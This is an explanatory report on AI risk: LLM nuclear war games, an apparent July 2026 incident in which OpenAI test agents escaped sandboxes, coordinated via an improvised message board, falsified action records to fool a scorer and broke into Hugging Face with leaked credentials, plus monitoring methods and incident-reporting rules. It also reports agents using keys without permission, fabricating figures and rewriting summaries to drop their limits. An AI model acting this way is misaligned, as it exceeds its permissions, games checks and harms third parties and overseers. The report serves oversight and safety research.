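GPT-5.2's opponents had come to expect restraint. In one game with a limit of 20 turns, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly announced stronger actions than it took, and in turn 19 Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would again avoid nuclear weapons. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real attack, but still predicted another empty threat.

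A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines could have made the same mistake as Gemini. GPT-5.2 was restrained in those games, but this was a poor predictor of what it would do when it was about to run out of time.

Time pressure may not be the whole explanation. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, some of which also included a threat to the survival of the model's country or government. That threat was not necessary for escalation, because GPT-5.2 also reached the level of nuclear use in both of its games over mineral deposits, where the stakes were economic. In that scenario, whoever held more territory at the deadline would win everything, so the rule for winning may have mattered as much as the time limit.

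### A scoring rule that rewarded escalation

The experiment's main weakness is that the game rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and the gain grew with the difference between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat destroyed military forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the territory score. A model trying to win therefore had little reason to make concessions, whereas a real leader would have many.

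The instructions also pushed the models towards the use of force. In one scenario, Payne told them that the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, he told them that allies would desert a leader who backed down. He also gave one of the two leaders an unpredictable and dramatic personality, which encouraged the model playing that role to behave erratically.

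Payne replies that the models received the same instructions and still behaved very differently. They also kept their distinctive styles whichever country they led. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how much of their shared escalation came from the instructions, because no game rewarded restraint and no humans played under the same rules.

Even so, the instructions did not make nuclear use inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons. Claude's game against itself, in a different scenario, ended after seven turns.

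If the 21 games were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share that reached the level of nuclear use would run from 76% to almost 100%. The rate is clearly high under this game's rules, but nobody knows what it would be with different incentives, and running more games under the same rules would not answer that question.

### Whether role-play predicts real advice

A model may behave differently when leading an imaginary country than when advising a real government. It may treat the exercise as a story or a game, since nobody can die. Payne accepts that the scenarios are artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He thinks armed forces are more likely to use AI to select targets, assess the risk of escalation and communicate in a crisis.

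Even OpenAI's forecasts from real conversations badly underestimated one kind of reward hacking, and a war game resembles real use much less than those conversations did.

But sensitivity to instructions could also be dangerous in real use. An official who consults a model during a crisis would also describe the stakes and the time left, perhaps in alarming terms. If a change in wording can change a model's advice from cautious to aggressive, its developer needs to test it with many descriptions of the same crisis, including some with deadlines. Payne's experiment can't be used to estimate how often a deployed model would give dangerous advice, but it shows that a model that behaves well in one version of a scenario may behave badly in another.

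### No examples, little time and no second attempt

The properties that make a domain dangerous for AI decisions are most extreme in nuclear warning. Nuclear-armed countries have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so neither an AI system nor its overseers have real examples to learn from. Developers can simulate as many wars as they want, but nobody can check whether real leaders would behave like the simulated ones.

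Decades of peace between nuclear powers are weak evidence of how large the risk is. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons by the end of 1949. If each of the 76 years from 1950 to 2025 counts as an independent test without a nuclear war, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk is about 4%. At that rate, the chance of a war within 50 years would be more than 85%. The true risk may be far lower, but the absence of a war cannot establish that. The years were also not really independent or alike, because the danger was concentrated in a few crises.

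A missile can cross from one continent to another in about half an hour, and detecting and assessing an attack takes up part of that time. A country can't recall nuclear missiles it has launched because of a false alarm, so Petrov's judgement could help only because he reached it within minutes.

Satellites and radar are useful checks on each other because sunlight on clouds doesn't affect both in the same way. But two AI systems trained on the same simulations might share a weakness, as the Go programs did.

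### What governments have promised

The main public commitments on AI and nuclear weapons are to keep people in control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either joint statement.

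These are political commitments with no inspection system. The joint American and Chinese statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system could still filter the warnings and write the summary a leader relies on. The American, British and French wording is stronger because it also covers the information that leads to a decision. But a person can be formally in control and still have no practical way to check what the software reports.

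The commitments also don't guarantee anyone enough time. Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has explicitly allowed it to use nuclear weapons when it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks these statements may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and that Russia may still prefer to wait for confirmation. If Russia did launch on a warning alone, a false alarm would be much more dangerous than it was in 1983.

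Governments may also see an advantage in giving up some control. In survey experiments that Payne cites, nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because people had less power to stop them. Similarly, Soviet officials in the 1980s considered letting a reserve command post launch a retaliatory strike automatically once it had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. They also considered telling the enemy when this mode was active. Documents from the time indicate that too few leaders supported the plan, and the Soviet Union never operated its system in that mode.

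## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents under test, and the monitoring of agents

The language models in Payne's war games could attack only imaginary countries, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the real servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen some of the agents' forbidden behaviour in May, and a security alarm had gone off two weeks before the break-in. The people who noticed these signs didn't understand how serious they were and let the testing continue.

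### A hacking test full of impossible tasks

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves the attack worked. The agents ran in sandboxes, sealed computing environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran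 on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks had no solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that supplied them all with software packages, and left a request for help there. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

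The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a reader pointed out that the published code for the test does include the check, so the agents' mistake was understandable.

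Groups of agents tried to swap their target programs for easier ones, interfere with the scorer and falsify records of their actions. These attempts led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. Agents got in with login credentials that the company's users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on the company's servers and copied four private code repositories.

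OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. Still, their account fits the sequence of events better, because agents that could already calculate every flag had little need for solutions.

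### Ten weeks of warnings

The dates in the following history of the agents' behaviour come from OpenAI's report, except for the start date of the new message board, which comes from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with a spreadsheet task needs files from the internet, which it cannot reach. It tries to get online through the package service and fails. |
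| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving each other notes on the service. |
| 26 May | Agents get online through the service. Around this time, an OpenAI team observes both the notes and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run whose agents are exchanging notes, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents brings the service down. Responders discover that agents have gained administrator control of it, and take it offline. |
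| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs. |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave notes and start the main message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in. It stops the ExploitGym runs. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this history as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The alarm of 27 June is the most instructive, because the responders correctly identified which test it came from and how the agents were communicating, but had no reason to think that agents passing notes could be dangerous. OpenAI says that even after the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the message board existed or why it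 mattered.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the routes that agents had used so far, but two days later agents were using different ones. KataGo's developers had the same trouble with ring attacks, and Waymo had it with closed lanes.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier and attributes it to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Each part was known or knowable beforehand, though the combination may have been unexpected. The test's developers had already said some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI had trained its models to keep working for long periods, and an internal team had seen the notes in May.

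The impossible tasks mattered a great deal. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of what the agents did next would have been hard to predict. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists what Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, got wrong. Before the investigation, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and were looking for answers. She didn't expect a thousand agents to cooperate, or individual agents to give up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something. Agents with little of their computing budget left came under pressure from other agents to run experiments that would probably end their own attempts,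 and several ran them.

### Behaviour that training had rewarded

According to OpenAI, the message board put the models outside their typical training distribution. They had learned to work together through an official tool, but in this case agents with separate tasks were cooperating through a service meant for something else.

But OpenAI's review of past training makes the behaviour look less novel. In rare cases, agents had improvised ways to communicate during training, even when the official tool was switched off, and training had reinforced this. Agents had also received rewards for other shortcuts. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. The research model behind most of the July activity had done part of its training during the weeks when agents could use the first message board.

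The break-in was therefore new from the designers' point of view, but the habits behind it lay partly inside the training distribution. A detector that compared the agents' behaviour with their training data might have classed some of it as familiar. To catch a bad habit learned in training, a monitor has to check behaviour against what the designers wanted.

Counting incidents would not have been enough either. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

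### Loss of control or a badly built test

Cotra sees the incident as a major warning. She considers it more than halfway from the reward hacking of six months earlier to a full takeover by AI systems. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. She thinks they could then corrupt the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the group.

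Others blamed the test. One LessWrong reader argued that impossible tasks are a standard way to provoke reward hacking, and that developers should retire ExploitGym immediately. A commenter on Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not used machines with no internet connection. Another doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description of a system that was trying very hard to finish its task and found that communicating and hiding information helped.

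OpenAI's experiments after the incident give this second view some support. Using the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. If these preliminary results hold up, the test conditions made a very large difference.

The test doesn't explain everything, though. The agent that tried to get online on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, and the one that first asked for help needed a protein database, so neither was taking a hacking test. Tasks also become impossible in ordinary work when a file is missing or a website is down, so removing impossible tasks from one test doesn't remove the underlying habit.

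The agents also often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered reporting the activity to anyone outside the group, and none that tried to alert a human.

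A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, although it continued to investigate them. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The evidence suggests that most of the agents were trying to pass a test rather than do damage. This is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but offers very little reassurance about control, because they had been instructed to use only the intended flaw.

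OpenAI does not choose between the two explanations. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. That conclusion seems right, because poor test design helps explain why so many agents looked for a way around their tasks, and weak isolation explains how they got out, but neither explains why so few of them stopped after writing that they should.

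### An attacker that did not know it was one

OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. The two companies had no established procedure for it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the incident on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

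The companies connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Nine days had passed since the agents first got into the servers, and ten since they found working credentials.

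OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). It shut down the workloads that used the research model and its close relatives. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it, because it had no equivalent of a software patch to remove a tendency that had developed over months of training.

That decision also made the incident harder to study. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model that had carried out most of the break-in, so they couldn't test how it would have behaved in slightly different conditions. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and focused on events from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include the behaviour in training, the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes the narrow period.

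OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, so one LessWrong reader said that nobody should call it independent. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing for the analysis. They say they stand by their conclusions and noted anything important that OpenAI removed. They also contradict OpenAI's account of the motive and disclose that agents falsified some records, so OpenAI evidently did not remove everything embarrassing. The report's limited scope is a more serious weakness, because the warnings of May and June were the best chance to prevent the break-in, and no outsider has examined how OpenAI handled them.

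The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that agents at Anthropic also escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the worst ones.

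### Why a harmful sequence can consist of normal steps

Suppose an agent has to move a folder to a new computer. It copies the folder and then deletes the original. Another agent deletes the original first and then tries to copy it. Both take the same two routine steps, but the second agent has lost the data.

A monitor that scores each step separately and adds up the scores will give both agents the same total, because a sum does not depend on order. To distinguish them, the monitor has to consider each step in light of the earlier ones. Many of the agents' steps leading to the July break-in were similarly ordinary, such as installing packages, reading a research paper, creating folders and uploading datasets.

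Scoring steps separately also produces many false alarms over a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags one normal step in 1,000, and an agent takes 2,000 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Making the threshold stricter reduces these alarms, but the monitor will then miss steps that are only slightly suspicious on their own.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, built a detector that reads the task and the agent's whole trajectory so far. Each step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the resulting observation. The detector classifies the trajectory as normal or anomalous and, if anomalous, gives the number of the first step that went wrong. In use, it would check at regular intervals. If it found an anomaly, the system would stop the agent, return to the state before the faulty step and let the agent try again.

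Labelled examples of real failures are scarce, so Liu and colleagues made their own. They started with 34,436 successful trajectories from an existing collection, covering reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and tasks in simulated physical settings. They picked a step, usually from the middle, and introduced an error. A language model then continued the trajectory as if the error had happened. Since the researchers had chosen the step, they knew where each anomaly began.

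The errors are of three kinds:

- Task failure, in which the agent reasons wrongly or uses a tool incorrectly.
- Inefficiency, in which it reaches the goal but goes in circles or takes a detour.
- Unwarranted continuation, in which it carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

The result was 31,742 anomalous trajectories, each paired with its normal original. People who reviewed a sample of 500 agreed with the automatic label in 96.2% of cases and with the location of the error in 94.5%. Liu and colleagues then trained a fairly small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the collection. They report that it beat general-purpose models, which had trouble detecting the anomalies and even more trouble locating them.

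### How far such a detector would have helped in July

Unwarranted continuation comes closest to what happened in the break-in. To create examples of it, Liu and colleagues removed tools that a task needed or gave the agent conflicting constraints, so that the right response was to report that the task could not be done. An alarm for unwarranted continuation would have been very useful on 8 July, when the first agent concluded that its task was impossible and kept going.

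None of the three definitions covers an agent that gets the right result quickly by forbidden means, because it hasn't failed, wasted steps or carried on for too long. To catch it, the detector would also need to know what the agent is allowed to do.

Liu and colleagues tested their detector on 10% of the samples from each task, so the test errors came from the same tasks as the training errors and were produced in the same way. Good results are therefore evidence that the detector recognises those three kinds of error, but much weaker evidence that it would recognise a kind nobody thought to introduce. OpenAI says its own new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its searches for this sort of behaviour with the benefit of hindsight, so the July incident is a poor test of whether the monitoring would catch the next unexpected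 behaviour.

If anomalies were rare, most alarms could also be false, a problem that already makes detectors of unfamiliar road scenes hard to use. Half of the trajectories in Liu and colleagues' collection are anomalous, so if a detector caught 90% of anomalies and wrongly flagged 5% of normal trajectories, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. If only one trajectory in 1,000 were anomalous, one alarm in 57 would be correct.

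Returning to an earlier state also has limits, because a company can restore a sandbox but not someone else's server, and it can't take back a password that an agent has already posted where a thousand others can read it. An alarm that comes one step late may therefore be good enough when an agent is working on a mathematics problem but useless when it is breaking into a system.

A detector that reads one trajectory at a time may miss what a group of agents is doing. A LessWrong reader worried that no single transcript would make harmful coordination obvious. In July many individual transcripts were quite explicit, but future ones may not be. A company can also monitor the group as a whole, for example by tracking how much traffic its agents send to a shared service. On 4 July heavy traffic brought the service down, which set off an alarm.

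### Reading the agents' reasoning

OpenAI is now expanding chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The July agents openly discussed in their reasoning how to falsify the record of their actions, but they showed no sign of trying to disguise the reasoning itself.

The record of actions was less reliable. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained steps where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious trials, and their AI tools missed some at first. A monitor should therefore take its data from a source the agent cannot access.

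Models may not keep revealing this much in their written reasoning. If developers punish a model for reasoning about cheating but still reward it for completed tasks, its best strategy is to cheat without writing about it. One LessWrong reader thinks some training for readable reasoning could avoid this, if that training is done separately and rewards only readability. Nobody in the discussion cited a test of this idea on a leading model.

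Another difficulty is that the monitor is usually a language model too. The investigators reviewed the agents with GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the attackers also ran on, and found that its reviews often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the reviewing model did not make clear that this was malicious. A second review suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the submission. Adding more copies of a reviewer helps very little if it overlooks the same things as the agent.

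### What people can supervise

Three investigators could not have read all the evidence. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours to read, or about 36 years of full-time work. The agents had produced nearly all of this text in less than a week. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI summaries, which they expect contain errors they did not catch.

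Asking a person to approve risky steps runs into a similar problem. If 1,200 agents each sent ten requests a day, and each request took a minute to judge, the reviews would take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts. Many requests would take far longer than a minute. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests is also likely to approve the next without much thought, for the same reasons that people accept a machine's bad advice.

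OpenAI's coding product, Codex, offers a mode that reduces this load. A second model reviews any action that needs special permission, then either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July trajectories that OpenAI tested. An agent that takes several dangerous actions gives the reviewer several chances to catch it. If the reviewer caught only 60% of dangerous actions and its errors were independent, the chance of it missing ten in a row would be about one in 10,000. But the errors may not be independent, because a reviewer that accepts an agent's excuse once may accept it every time.

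The wording of an approval request can matter as much as who answers it. Two episodes show this among the July agents, which had their own approval rules. One agent announced a risky step on the message board and went ahead when nobody objected within about 40 seconds. Another, which had gained access to an email account, wanted to write to a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It asked for consent or a veto and waited. A different agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the email was never sent, as far as the transcripts show. These are only anecdotes, but a rule that treats silence as permission gives no protection when the people who should object are busy or asleep.

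People can arguably still supervise agents if their job is narrower. They need a small number of serious alarms, the authority to stop the agents and a clear rule for doubtful cases, but they don't need to read everything or approve every step. OpenAI's new procedure is a step toward this. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alarms reach someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

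This rule would probably have changed the decision of 27 June, when the responders let the run continue because they had no proof that the agents were dangerous. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alarm was false before letting it continue.

A one-hour delay would also have been short enough in July, because on 11 July more than 11 hours passed between the first successful extraction of files from a Hugging Face server and the moment an agent could run its own code there. Faster agents could shorten that time, but the most important delay in this case was the nine days before anyone at OpenAI knew of the break-in.

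Some alarms need no judgement about what is normal. OpenAI is adding decoys to its systems as tripwires. A simple decoy would be a fake password that no legitimate task requires. Any attempt to use it is suspicious, however the agent found it and whatever it was trying to do. Like the five-second trading pause, such an alarm doesn't require a list of possible causes. It fails if the agent recognises the decoy or never comes across it.

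OpenAI can reasonably adopt a rule that favours stopping because pausing a test uses up some of its time and computing power but harms nobody outside the company. Agents in regular use may be harder to stop safely. Stopping one halfway through moving a hospital's prescriptions to a new system could leave doctors with two incomplete lists, so the hospital would first need a safe way to finish or undo the move.

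## Reporting near misses before they become accidents

An OpenAI team saw agents passing notes and reaching the internet more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. San Francisco's dispatchers struggled to get help from Waymo's emergency hotline six months before the blackout. Neither event is known to have injured anyone, and most AI reporting rules cover only events that cause harm. Aviation has collected reports of near misses for 50 years, partly because its worst accidents are too rare to provide enough lessons on their own.

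### What a near miss adds to a record without accidents

Suppose that robotaxis complete a million freeway trips without killing a road worker, but drive into closed lanes on 40 of those trips. With no deaths, the usual 95% upper bound is about three deaths per million trips. The expected number of deaths is the number of entries into closed lanes times the chance that an entry kills someone. If that chance is one in 1,000, a million trips would cause 0.04 deaths on average, far below the bound. If it is one in ten, they would cause four on average, and the chance of 40 entries without a death would be only about 1.5%.

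Engineers can't directly observe how likely a near miss was to kill someone, so they have to estimate it from what else would have had to go wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this for power reactors since 1979. It estimates how likely each incident was to end in damage to the reactor core, and counts the incident as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million.

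A description of a new kind of failure is often more useful than an estimate of its frequency. A single report of a car steering between two cones can give engineers a scenario that was missing from their tests.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

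Since 1976, the space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report anything they consider unsafe, including their own errors. NASA does not employ these people and has no power to punish them.

Reporters give their names so that analysts can call them with questions. The analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, then remove the names and other identifying details and send back a dated slip as proof of the report. They alert the FAA or the manufacturer to urgent hazards and add reports to a public database.

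The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, the dated slip can still protect the reporter from a fine or a suspended licence, but only if the violation was unintentional, the reporter filed within ten days, and the reporter had no violation in the previous five years.

It is hard to prove that any of this prevents crashes. US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, but aircraft, training and cockpit warnings also improved over the decades. The TWA crash is good evidence that a near miss can contain the exact warning another crew needs, but much weaker evidence about how often that happens.

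Reporting is also selective. Pilots have more reason to report an error and claim protection if they know a controller saw it. NASA therefore warns that its counts are only a minimum. If 500 pilots report flying at the wrong altitude, this probably happened at least 500 times (less any duplicates), but it might have happened 50,000 times.

Near-miss records also don't prevent accidents unless someone acts on them, as the end of that 16-year run shows. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, then found in existing records that airliners and helicopters had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024. That was about once in every 11,000 of the airport's 944,179 commercial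 takeoffs and landings. The records gave a true rate because they also covered flights that nobody had reported, but the FAA had not acted on the pattern in time.

### What AI laws require companies to report

In the US, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a crash if their automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, and it also covers cars that contribute to someone else's crash. But a company doesn't have to report that its robotaxi sped past road workers in a closed lane if no crash results.

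NHTSA used to require the most serious crashes to be reported within one day. It now allows five days, partly because its follow-up often took several days, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The agency estimates that its latest changes cut the reporting burden from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

NHTSA's crash reporting order runs until April 2028, and the agency has announced plans to make it permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. The agency can also investigate events that don't involve a crash. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote to developers on 8 July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Two weeks later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told Congress that safety oversight should include national data sharing.

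California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of state rules, requires a company applying for a first driverless permit to submit a year of data on immobilised cars and certain braking events, whether or not there was a crash. A car that drives smoothly into a closed lane might fall into neither category.

Other laws cover AI models or systems more generally. The table compares them with NHTSA's order.

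| Rule | Who receives the report, and how fast | Must a company report a strange but harmless event? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | NHTSA, within five days for serious crashes and by the 15th of the next month for lesser ones | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only for some deception by a model |
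| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Largely as in California |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | National authorities, within 15 days; ten days for a death; two days for the gravest disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025 | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | Usually not |

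SB 53 applies to developers of the largest AI models. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve actual harm. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents passed notes in May without any known attempt to hide them from the company, so the fourth category probably did not apply. The records that agents falsified in July come closer to fitting it, but a regulator would still have to decide whether trying to fool a test's scorer counts as evading the developer's controls, and whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely.

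The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's.

In the EU, a serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The two dates for high-risk systems reflect a postponement adopted in July 2026. The earlier date applies to uses the act lists, such as hiring, and the later date applies to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

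A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days for general-purpose models. OpenAI signed it, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that it covers security breaches and serious harm, so an episode that became public in September 2026 did not clearly fit. OpenAI's agents had filled a dormant German wiki with about 17,000 posts. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). After outside researchers published the story, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

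### OpenAI's voluntary reports

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Misalignment here means behaviour that does not match a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it and whether to tell the public.

OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline. OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

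The first six reports include several strange events that did little or no known harm. In one, a model asked for earnings figures searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When that failed, it made the figures up. In another, a model had found an answer but needed a source to cite, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a third, in which an unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal limits. OpenAI found 27 instances of this behavior.

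Calculating a rate from the 27 instances requires knowing how many summaries OpenAI checked. They would be 0.27% of 10,000 summaries, but 0.00027% of ten million. OpenAI warns that the six reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. They include only what employees noticed and flagged, and what the company chose to publish. A rise in reports next year could mean worse models, better monitoring or more willingness to publish.

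The framework might have given useful warning of the agents' behaviour. If someone had flagged the notes and internet access on 26 May as a case for minor investigation, the 12-day target would have fallen on 11 June, a month before the break-in began. But OpenAI would have chosen the track, whereas an airline cannot stop its pilots from reporting to NASA.

OpenAI says it observed the six cases over the past six months, although The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one to October 2025. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months late. OpenAI says it wants to work with other developers and regulators on more objective criteria, and is preparing ways to report incidents to the US government.

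### The Loss of Control Observatory

Users can notice incidents that a company does not publish. The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has searched posts on the social network X for such incidents since November 2025. It records cases in which a model shows signs of deliberate deception, manipulation or getting around safety rules.

The Russian magazine Profile (2026) gives an Australian example that no law in the table would cover. A personal AI agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to make room for its owner, who did not know about it. The agent apologised but could not put the stranger back.

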